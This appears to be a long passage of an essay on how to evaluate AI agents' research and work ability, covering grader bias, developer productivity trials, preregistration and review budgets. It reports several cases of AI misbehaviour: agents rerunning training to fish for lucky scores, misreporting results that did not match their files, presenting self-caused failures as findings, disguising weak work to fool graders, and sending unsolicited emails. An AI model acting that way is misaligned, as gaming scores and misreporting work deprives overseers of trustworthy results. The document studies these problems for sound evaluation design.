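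However, the agents had far fewer resources than in the two-paper test. Each paper cost about $9 and took 4 to 13 hours on average, compared with more than $1,100 and six days in that test. Faster processors did not raise Codex's scores, but nobody tested the agents with a hundred times the budget.

The verdict also depended on how closely the graders looked. An automatic reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as a typical submission to ICLR 2025 (5.42). Zhang and colleagues checked this reviewer on 200 human papers whose fate they knew. It gave the accepted ones 5.59 on average and the rejected ones 5.34. With the spread they report, it would rank a random accepted paper above a random rejected one only about 60% of the time, so its favourable scores mean little. (The conference's own reviewers separated the two groups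 by 1.52 points, but that comparison is unfair, because their scores helped decide which papers got in.)

The three agents then reviewed all the papers again with access to the code and results, and Claude Code's average score fell by 0.85 points. Two of the study's authors also inspected each paper and its files. They found that 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's contained results or settings that did not match the files.

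The inspectors knew that AI had written every paper they examined. This probably had little effect on the mismatches they found, since a number either matches the file or doesn't. But nobody inspected human papers the same way, and some of those would presumably have lost points too if someone had checked their code. The inspection also deliberately excluded novelty, so it is better evidence that the agents' experiments were unreliable than that their ideas were poor.

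*ResearchGym* uses a program instead of human graders to score results. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took the code of five prominent conference papers from 2025, removed the method that each paper had proposed, and asked an agent based on GPT-5 to beat the older methods that remained. The agent had three attempts at each paper. It succeeded in only one of the 15 attempts, but in that one it also beat the method that the paper had proposed.

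One success in five papers is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The ScientistTwo system, described at the start, beat the best human result on 86 of 107 problems, which were also scored by a program. The two results differ in model, scaffold, budget and choice of problems, and ScientistTwo's developers tested their own system, so nobody can say which difference matters most.

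The evaluation most similar to the two-paper test is InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training a language model. They compared the results with those of a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of the paper's gains on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training and excluding gains from gaming the score.

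| Study | Cases | Main models | Who graded | Did they know the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-paper test (July 2026) | 2 questions | Opus 4.8 | Authors of the original papers | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues (May 2026) | 117 papers in 13 fields | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | AI reviewers, then the study's authors | The authors did |
| Garikaparthi and colleagues (February 2026) | 5 papers | GPT-5 | A program | Does not apply |
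| Owen and Bye (October 2026) | 1 paper | Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Benchmark scores, then researchers who checked the work | Yes |

The studies had different results on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the two-paper test. In InnovationEval, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". One likely reason is that the agents in InnovationEval had to raise a score, while those in the two-paper test had to write a convincing paper. An agent's honesty on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about its honesty on the other.

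### When agreement is weak evidence

The studies agree on the main point, that agents rarely match good human research. *ResearchGym* scores agents with a program, which removes the risk that an evaluator is prejudiced against AI or favors their own answer. Agents still failed, so biased evaluators are a less likely explanation for the two rejections.

But all four studies compared agents with people who had already succeeded. Garikaparthi and colleagues picked five papers from 1,387 that conferences had singled out. InnovationEval used a single paper whose method worked. Other researchers may have tried the same problems and failed, but the agents were not compared with them. None of the studies gave the question to a second human team, and a typical researcher given a week might well have failed too. ResearchArena used the standard of a top venue, which most human submissions also fail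 to meet. The two-paper test has less of this problem because its original papers were still under review, but even those projects had produced full papers.

A shared flaw limits how much confidence several studies can add. If four studies each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly reporting failure, the chance that all four were wrong would be only 0.16%. But if there were also a 10% chance that comparing agents with successful people made a capable agent look incapable in every study, the chance that all four were wrong would be at least 10%, and a fifth study of the same kind could not bring it below that.

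The four studies are much better evidence against the claim that agents can reliably replace the people who wrote these papers than against the claim that agents do research about as well as an average researcher would on the same question. They don't refute the second claim.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI also tested AI models on its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work.

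Epoch would still have rejected or sent back work that scored 65%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The agents in the two-paper test similarly drew large conclusions from weak experiments.

Hong and colleagues do not state in their summary who applied the requirements or whether those people knew which model had produced what. Epoch's staff have an interest in the answer, since the question is whether AI can do their jobs. A detailed list of requirements leaves less room for bias than a single overall grade, but some requirements, such as whether a chart is too cluttered, still call for judgment.

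Less than four weeks later, Epoch tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that all six models again fell short of the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points more than Fable 5.1 had scored in October, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, the same as its predecessor. Someone extrapolating from a single company's models would have expected either rapid automation or none, depending on the company.

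It's hard to tell how much of the 17 points is real improvement. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented but plausible figure), the average gap over 11 tasks has a margin of error of about 17 points. Other evidence suggests that Fable improved. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, score Fable 5.2 at 174 on Epoch's index of benchmark results and Fable 5.1 at 166.

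Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task before the October results came out, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing such tasks is a sensible way to focus on what AI still can't do. But if Epoch keeps removing tasks once models master them, it will keep finding that models fail at the remaining ones, no matter how much of its work it has handed over to AI. Readers would need to know how many tasks Epoch has removed as well as the scores on the rest.

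### Programmers with and without AI

Studies of programming disagree more clearly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

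METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. METR (2026) gives these results, with those of the first trial for comparison:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

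METR calls the new data very weak evidence of how much AI helped. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, even for half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove more people away. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have saved the most time, so the real savings were probably larger than it measured.

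*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study than METR's, and covers 802 developers at a single software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that engineers should use AI to double their output of *pull requests* (proposed code changes). The company came close to that target in the tenth month.

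A small trial found that AI slowed programmers down, while a study with fifty times as many developers found that output per person roughly doubled. Sampling error, different measures and better AI models could each explain part of the difference.

Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the change between METR's two trials. The shift from 19% slower to 18% faster is about 2.3 standard errors, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time if the trials were independent. This calculation assumes that METR's intervals properly account for the small number of developers. The ten developers who returned for the second trial chose to do so, and may not have been typical of the original 16.

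The company study is also subject to sampling error, despite its 802 developers. They all worked under the same management with the same tools, so they count as only one case of what happens when a company sets such a target. Conditions were also very favourable, because the company set no limit on AI spending. He et al. suggest treating the effect as an upper bound.

The two groups also measured different things, since Becker and colleagues measured the hours a fixed task took, while He and colleagues counted pull requests per month. Both results can be true of the same person. A developer might need ten hours for a task without AI and twelve with it, but be able to supervise two AI agents at once. Each task would then take 20% longer, but in sixty hours she would finish ten tasks instead of six. Some of METR's later participants did work on something else while they waited for an agent,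 and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Becker and colleagues had warned that AI can inflate counts of pull requests, for example if people split their work into smaller pieces. When He and colleagues checked for this, they found that the additional pull requests were larger than earlier ones. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase, and the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. But each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment, so they may have missed more problems. The amount of useful software may have risen less than the number of pull requests.

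The evidence that better models explain the rest is mixed. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 96 Google engineers in which AI shortened a complex task by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. Those engineers used AI tools from the summer of 2024, which were older than the ones that apparently slowed down METR's developers, so better models can't explain that difference. The Google engineers worked on a task chosen for them, while METR's developers worked on code they knew very well, where AI had less to add.

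At the company, each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI. It kept rising with further use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level after He and colleagues adjusted for company-wide trends. They found no clearly larger gain for AI users after any of three major model releases, which suggests that practice mattered more than any single new model. However, the company did not record which model each developer used, and the share of pull requests it labelled as AI-written rose fastest after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so He and colleagues could not determine the size of its effect.

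The 2025 trial's result was probably correct for its 16 developers, but it is very weak evidence about programmers at the end of 2026. In a post on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) wrote that it was less confident in the slowdown than in the simpler message that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. That finding doesn't depend on whether AI helps or hurts, so it may still hold for newer models.

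### How quickly results expire

The Remote Labor Index shows how fast a failure rate can become outdated. It consists of 240 freelance projects, such as product designs and animated advertisements, and human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of the projects when the index first appeared, and on 15.8% less than eight months later. With 240 projects, the 95% intervals are roughly 1% to 5% and 12% to 21%, so luck can't explain the rise. But the later agents had stronger scaffolds, including a second agent that criticised the work, so not all of the gain came from the models.

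The odds of success rose about sevenfold in that time, doubling roughly every three months. Nobody knows whether open-ended research is improving at the same pace. If it were, and an agent had a 5% chance of writing an acceptable paper in July 2026, its successor would have had about a 15% chance by December. Two rejections are too few to distinguish either figure from zero, so they couldn't show when such a change had happened.

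The two main runs also used Claude Opus 4.8, which was not the strongest model available. It matched the professional on 8.3% of the freelance projects, while Fable 5 did so on 15.8%. Part of the gap between the two-paper test's results and the best models' performance therefore existed from the start.

Tests, like results, can become outdated. While Owen and Bye were finishing InnovationEval, Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models whose training data probably included the paper that the agents were supposed to rediscover. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, apparently by rebuilding part of the published method from memory without acknowledging it, so its score was no longer evidence of invention. A test built on an unpublished paper works only until the paper comes out and the next models train on it, so anyone who wants to track progress needs a steady supply of new papers. But new papers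 may be easier or harder than the old ones, and with one or two per round, nobody could tell whether a change in scores came from the papers or the models.

Automatic graders can also go out of date, because a judge tested on older models becomes too generous as newer models get better at producing work that looks finished. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge until its verdicts on four older systems matched people's, with about 3% of projects accepted. The judge then accepted GPT-5.5's work on 17.9% of the projects, while people accepted 6.25%. GPT-5.5 had disguised one weak 3D model with a picture from an image generator, which a judge could catch only by opening the 3D file. METR's latest review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that measuring AI research ability is getting harder for people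 as well.

A finding that AI failed at a task can go out of date when a newer model succeeds, whereas a genuine success remains proof that an AI can do the task.

### Do the mathematical proofs of late 2026 settle the question?

In late 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics, and computers checked the proofs. These results do not necessarily mean that the two rejections were wrong or out of date, though it seems strange that AI could settle questions that defeated mathematicians for decades but not write an acceptable conference paper.

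The proofs refute one broad explanation of the rejections, that AI systems can't produce original ideas. But the two kinds of work differ in how an agent finds out that it has made a mistake. In mathematics, people had already stated the problem exactly, and a proof checker rejects every invalid step, so a system can try thousands of bad ideas and keep the one that works. The agents in the two-paper test had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer and whether their evidence was strong enough, and they got these decisions wrong.

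A numerical score doesn't protect against lucky results the way a proof checker does, because a proof checker rejects a false proof no matter how many times it is run. Training results vary by chance, and the best of ten runs with an unchanged method will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above that method's average. The agents in InnovationEval could therefore appear to make progress without having discovered anything.

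The proofs also don't confirm that AI is good at mathematics but bad at machine-learning research. The companies used newer models for the mathematics, some of them unreleased, and may have spent far more on computing. Nobody knows how those models would have done on the two research questions. To separate the effect of the subject from that of the model, someone would have to test the same system, with a similar budget, on both open mathematical problems and unpublished machine-learning questions.

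## How should a study be designed when only a few cases are affordable?

A team with a small budget should improve its design before it adds cases, because new questions asked under a flawed design will have the same flaw. A better design can't provide the evidence that more cases would, but it can keep some of the bias out of the few verdicts the team can afford and help outsiders find the errors that remain.

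### Fixing the plan in advance

*Preregistration* means publishing the design, measures and analysis before seeing any results. It limits researcher degrees of freedom, because readers can compare what a team did with what it had planned.

The best-known evidence comes from psychology, where some journals publish *registered reports*. Reviewers judge the question and method before the researchers collect data, and the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

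Part of the gap could arise because many registered reports repeat earlier experiments whose findings people doubt. Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology*, an earlier version of the analysis, reports rates of 36% for replications and 54% for original studies, which is still far below 96%.

A journal's promise to publish may matter more than the plan itself. In ordinary preregistration, researchers post a plan, but no journal commits to publishing the results. In 193 psychology studies preregistered this way, an average of 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 instead of 116. Researchers who choose to preregister may differ from those who don't, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that posting a plan is not enough to stop selective reporting.

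A team testing AI can make a similar promise without a journal. Before the first run, it can announce which questions it will use, how many runs it will pay for and when it will publish the scores. Outsiders will then notice if a run is missing from the published scores.

Preregistration is already official advice for some AI tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls it best practice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators should agree on the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start setting up the model.

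*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that AI researchers need preregistration more than psychologists do, because they can try more settings and each extra try costs almost nothing. With five prompts, four models, three levels of randomness and two ways of reading the answers, one experiment has 120 possible versions.

Few teams will try 120 versions of a six-day run that costs thousands of dollars, so they make more of their choices during a run or when they interpret it. The plan for a shadow evaluation should therefore specify who will grade the papers, which score counts as success, which crashes excuse a failure, whether the deadline can move and which behaviours the team will count in the logs.

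The International Network advises evaluators to keep the items they use for tuning prompts and settings completely separate from those that produce the final score, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

Two questions are too few to divide that way, and the two-paper test used the same two for its pilots and main runs. A team could instead run its pilots on a published paper. The agent might find the answer online, which would invalidate its score, but the team would still learn whether the scaffold crashes and whether the agent understands its instructions.

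#### Fast-moving models and exploratory work

Preregistration can keep pace with new AI models, because a team can post a dated plan online in an afternoon. A registered report may be too slow, since a journal can take months to review the plan, and Epoch AI published results for newer models less than four weeks after its October results. Instead of naming a model, the plan can give a rule for choosing one, such as taking the publicly available model that ranks highest on a particular index on the day of the first run. If a better model comes out halfway through, the team can finish the planned runs and add the new model as a separate comparison. The team can reuse the plan with new questions in the next round.

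A plan needs to cover only the claims that the team wants readers to treat as tests, such as the scores. Strict plans suit exploratory work badly. Before the first shadow evaluation, nobody could have listed all five failure modes that the team later found in the logs. The team can read the logs without a fixed plan, label what it finds as exploratory and turn it into predictions for the next round.

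Kirgis and colleagues are in a good position to do this because they plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers.

A team can also depart from its plan, as Fujimura did, if it reports the change and gives readers enough data to see what difference it made.

### Recording forecasts

Writing down a forecast before the first run guards against hindsight bias, since many people who learn that two papers failed will feel that they had expected it. It also helps a team see which of its results are surprising. In the two-paper test, for instance, 4 of 11 forecasters expected the agent to misreport or lie about an experiment's success, and 2 of 11 expected it to do something catastrophic.

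Forecasts also help readers see which opinions a small study should change. Two failures are almost 200 times as likely under a forecast of 30% success on each question as under a forecast of 95%. They are only about 1.7 times as likely under a forecast of 10% as under one of 30%, so sceptics and moderates can still disagree.

Collecting forecasts does not make the verdicts more accurate. It can even do harm if the forecasters also grade the papers, as two people did in the two-paper test, because a grader who has predicted failure has a small stake in being right. It is better to collect forecasts from people who will not grade anything, and to define success precisely enough that nobody can argue about it afterwards.

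### Outside evaluators

Evaluators from outside the team have no stake in its success. The best ones know the wider topic but have no answer of their own to defend. A team that can afford it should also use an original author, who may notice things the outside evaluators miss.

Kirgis and colleagues mention a similar study of the natural sciences by Ahmed and colleagues, in which the graders had not written the original papers. But those papers were already public, so an agent with web access could have found the answers. A team that wants both outside graders and unpublished questions has to persuade authors to share their manuscripts in confidence.

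Google DeepMind has tested another way to keep material confidential. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot in which a secure computing environment hid the outside evaluators' test prompts from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluators. This makes it harder for a company to train on the test. But "double-blind" means something different here than in peer review or medicine, and the method does not prevent graders from knowing that an AI did the work.

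### Control papers

A *control paper* is a paper of known quality that the team places among the papers the evaluators grade. If evaluators reject the agent's paper but accept a good control, this shows that they do not reject everything. In the two-paper test, neither the experts nor the AI referees had a chance to show this.

Control papers with known flaws are informative too. In 1998, Baxt and colleagues reported sending a medical journal's reviewers a made-up manuscript with ten major errors. Of the 199 reviewers who gave a recommendation, 117 rejected it, 67 asked for revisions and 15 accepted it, but 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Because reviewers can reject a paper without noticing a serious flaw, teams should check whether evaluators find the known flaws in a control paper as well as what score they give it.

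In a shadow evaluation, the best control is the human authors' own paper, which is already available and answers the same question as the agent's. Outside evaluators can grade the two together before the human paper becomes public. They should not learn which is which, and the team should include papers on other questions to make the pairing less obvious.

One control per evaluator is still very little. Suppose a good control is truly one point better than a bad one, and the random part of each score has a standard deviation of one point. A single evaluator will put the two in the wrong order 24% of the time. Averaging the scores of three evaluators reduces this to 11%. If the controls are two points apart, a single evaluator gets the order wrong only 8% of the time. A team should pick controls that are clearly good or clearly bad, because a borderline paper is not a useful test of an evaluator.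 Such controls can reveal an evaluator who rejects everything, but they cannot show whether that evaluator can tell a 3 from a 4.

A paper's quality is also hard to establish, because conference committees often disagree. A paper that several reviewers independently liked is a safer choice than one that was only accepted.

### More than one model and scaffold

If an agent fails in one scaffold, the scaffold may have caused the failure. Running a second model in a second scaffold, as the two-paper test did, makes this less likely, but because both change at once, any difference in results could come from either. Separating their effects requires running two models in each of two scaffolds, and at $3,000 a run, those four runs cost $12,000 for a single question.

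Splitting the questions between two scaffolds is cheaper than running every question with both. A team with twelve questions can choose six at random for one scaffold and use the other scaffold for the rest. This takes no more runs than using one scaffold throughout, and the average score depends less on the quirks of either. The team will still learn little about which scaffold is better, because two groups of six questions can reveal only a very large difference.

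### Reporting every attempt

A team can counter selective publication by listing every run it started, including pilots, crashed runs and runs whose papers it thought too poor to grade. The International Network recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, and recording which settings the team tried, which it discarded and why.

A list is reliable only if the people who write it are honest. To help check this, readers can compare the announced number of runs with the number in the report.

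### Keeping and releasing records

Many arguments about small studies start because nobody said what the study was measuring. Kapoor and colleagues give two examples, Carlini's C compiler and a web browser that hundreds of agents built from scratch at the software company Cursor. Both were impressive as tests of whether agents can work productively for a long time, but less impressive as finished software. Users complained that the compiler failed on "hello world", the simplest program a beginner writes, and that the browser's welcome page froze. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask experimenters to first state what they are measuring and what the result would imply.

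They also recommend recording when, why and how people helped the agent, reporting the cost, and analysing and releasing the logs. The cost matters because a failure at $100 is weaker evidence than a failure at $10,000. Cost can also change during a run. In the iPhone app experiment, the agent cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3 by keeping shorter notes and handing the monitoring to subagents.

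They also suggest having a second agent watch the first in real time. In the AI Village, a project that gives agents computers and open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. A reviewer who reads the logs a week later is too late to stop such emails, and may also miss things, because the logs of one long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens.

Publishing the logs lets other people look for what the team missed, but logs cannot show what the agent would have done with a different budget or different instructions. They can also contain secrets, so a team has to search the files before releasing them. One agent in the two-paper test saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository.

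Openness also conflicts with keeping a test out of later models' training data. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), suggests sharing different amounts with the public, trusted outsiders and the developer. When a paper is still unpublished, as the TabPFN paper was, a team could show the agent's work and logs to two or three outside experts in confidence and publish their reviews immediately.

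The ministry's list of minimum disclosures covers the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty of the result and any conflicts of interest. The ministry also warns that very rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming or hold back new methods.

Most official guidance from 2026 concerns a different kind of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is a request for comments on a draft about benchmarks, and the International Network explicitly excludes tests of agents, assessments by experts and open-world evaluations. Much of the advice on records also applies to small studies, but following a checklist for multiple-choice questions does not make a study of two research papers sound.

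### Working with opponents

An *adversarial collaboration* can do more to reduce bias than a declaration of the team's views. In such a study, people who expect opposite results design the test together and agree beforehand on what would count against each prediction. Kirgis and colleagues invite such collaborations for their follow-up studies but have not yet reported one.

Psychologists have used the method for decades. In the 1980s, Miriam Erez found that people worked harder towards goals they had helped to set, while Gary Latham found that goals set by someone else worked just as well. They designed a series of experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator, and published the results in 1988. Much of the disagreement came from the instructions. Latham's experimenters had explained why the assigned goal was worth reaching, while Erez's had simply announced it. When people heard a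 reason, assigned goals did about as well as goals they had helped to set.

Two teams testing the same AI model could easily disagree because each writes its own prompts and scaffold, and neither may realise which line affects the result. If the teams worked together, they would have to compare those details before publishing opposite conclusions.

A single collaboration may not settle the matter, so small joint studies need repeating as much as any others. In 1997, the sceptic Richard Wiseman and the parapsychologist Marilyn Schlitz tested whether people can sense that someone is staring at them over a video link. They used the same laboratory, equipment and procedure, but only Schlitz's participants showed an effect. In a later joint study, published in 2006, neither researcher found one. The first result may have been due to chance, or the two may have treated their participants differently.

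To test an agent on AI research, optimists and sceptics could divide the work according to their motives. The optimists would build the scaffold and write the prompts, since they have the most reason to get the best out of the agent. The sceptics would look for leaked answers and hidden human help. Both would approve the questions, the evaluators and the passing score. They could still share a mistaken assumption, for example that the agent should be asked to produce a conference paper.

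### A worked budget

Suppose a team wants to know the average score of an agent's papers and can get 24 expert reviews. Scores vary because some questions suit the agent better than others (a variance of 0.6), repeated runs on the same question differ (0.4), and evaluators disagree (1.0). These figures are invented, but they imply a reliability of 0.5 for a single review, the top of the range estimated for conferences.

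If the agent makes one run on each of $q$ questions and the team divides the 24 reviews evenly, the standard error of the average score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6+0.4}{q}+\frac{1.0}{24}}.$$

| Questions | Reviews per paper | Standard error | 95% margin of error | Cost of the runs at $3,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.74 | ±1.4 points | $6,000 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.35 | ±0.7 points | $36,000 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.29 | ±0.6 points | $72,000 |

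The two-question design wastes most of its reviews. Even with unlimited reviews, its standard error would stay at 0.71, because two questions are too few to represent the rest. More runs would not help much. Six runs on each of the two questions would cost as much as one run on each of twelve questions, but the standard error would be 0.61 instead of 0.35.

Going from 12 questions to 24 doubles the cost of the runs, lowers the standard error by less than 0.07 points, and removes the second review of each paper. With only one review, a team that sees a low score can't tell whether the paper was weak or the evaluator was harsh. A second review lets the team estimate how much evaluators disagree, by halving the squared difference between each paper's two scores and averaging over the papers. The middle design, with 12 questions and two reviews per paper, is therefore the best choice for most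 purposes.

Twelve pairs still give only a rough estimate of the evaluator variance. If the estimate were 1.0, the 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 2.7.

The price of a review matters too. With these variances, the most precise design for a fixed total budget uses

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a run}}{\text{cost of a review}}}$$

reviews per paper. Two reviews are therefore ideal if a run costs $3,000 and a review $750. An expert who spends days on a paper would probably cost more, and then one review per paper would give a slightly more precise average. The second review would still be worth paying for, as the price of knowing how far the experts agree.

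These figures assume 24 independent reviews. If two evaluators each graded all twelve papers, and half of the evaluator variance came from one person being generally stricter than the other, the standard error would rise from 0.35 to 0.60. Recruiting more evaluators and giving each fewer papers can therefore improve the study without any extra runs.

A team would also need data to estimate its variances. NIST has shown how to divide the variation in benchmark scores into its sources, but variances from benchmark questions are a poor guide to those of week-long projects. A pilot with several questions and two reviews of each paper would be a better start.

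Reading the logs may be the bottleneck. The two-paper project spent over a hundred hours on the logs of five runs, so twelve runs would take at least 240 hours at the same rate. The team could read the logs of two or three runs closely and search the rest for specific failures it had listed in advance.

### Two panels

The middle design still can't show whether the evaluators marked the papers down because an AI wrote them. To find out, the team can add the twelve human papers on the same questions and recruit two panels from the same pool of experts. One panel grades all 24 papers blind. The other grades the same papers knowing which ones are by an AI and which by people. Suppose that these are the average scores:

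| Papers | Blinded panel | Informed panel | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.8 | 2.3 | −0.5 |
| Human | 3.9 | 3.7 | −0.2 |

It would be wrong to put the whole drop of 0.5 points down to the AI label. The informed panel also gave the human papers 0.2 points less, perhaps because it happened to include stricter people. The label effect is the change in the AI papers' scores minus the change in the human papers' scores:

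$$(2.3-2.8)-(3.7-3.9) = -0.5+0.2 = -0.3.$$

The subtraction works because both panels read the same papers. A paper's true quality adds the same amount to both panels' scores, so it cancels in each row. A difference in strictness between the panels changes both rows equally, so it cancels when we subtract one row from the other. This leaves only the effect of the labels, which may combine a penalty for the AI with a bonus for the humans, since the informed panel knew which papers came from each.

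Researchers must assign the experts to panels at random. If the informed panel were made up of the papers' original authors, the result would mix the label effect with their expertise and their attachment to their own answers. Original authors can form a third group that grades only the agents' papers. After grading, the blinded panel should guess each paper's label to test whether the blinding worked.

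Unfortunately, label effects are hard to measure precisely. Each of the four averages has its own random error, so with $n$ independent reviews behind each average and an evaluator variance of 1.0, the standard error of the label effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{n}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With one review of each paper per panel, $n$ is 12 and the standard error is 0.58. This takes 48 reviews, twice as many as before. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a quarter of a point, about the size found for literary texts, the team would need roughly 500 reviews for each average, or 2,000 in all.

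Giving every evaluator one AI paper and one human paper helps because it cancels out differences in how strict evaluators are. If strictness accounts for half of the evaluator variance, twelve people in each panel would reduce the standard error to 0.41, giving a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 points. That margin is too wide to detect a typical label effect, but narrow enough to rule out a two-point penalty if the measured effect is close to zero. Prejudice would have to lower a score by that much to turn an acceptance into a 2, so even a modest two-panel study could check whether prejudice caused a clear rejection.

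### A checklist for readers

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking two questions about every AI evaluation: what it measured, and what claims that supports. For example, a model that can spot errors planted in a laboratory protocol may be no help to someone whose experiment has failed. For small studies of AI capability, these more specific questions are also useful:

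1. How many independent questions did the study use? Extra runs, reviews and log entries on the same question do not count.
2. Who chose the questions, and could the agent have seen the answers?
3. Did the team publish its plan before the first run, and does it list every change?
4. How many runs did it start, and what happened to the ones without a score?
5. Who graded the work, and did they know that an AI had done it?
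6. Did the evaluators have their own answer to the question, or a stake in the result?
7. Did the same evaluators also grade good and bad work by people?
8. Could a better scaffold, a larger budget or a newer model plausibly change the verdict?
9. Can outsiders read the papers, the reviews and the logs?
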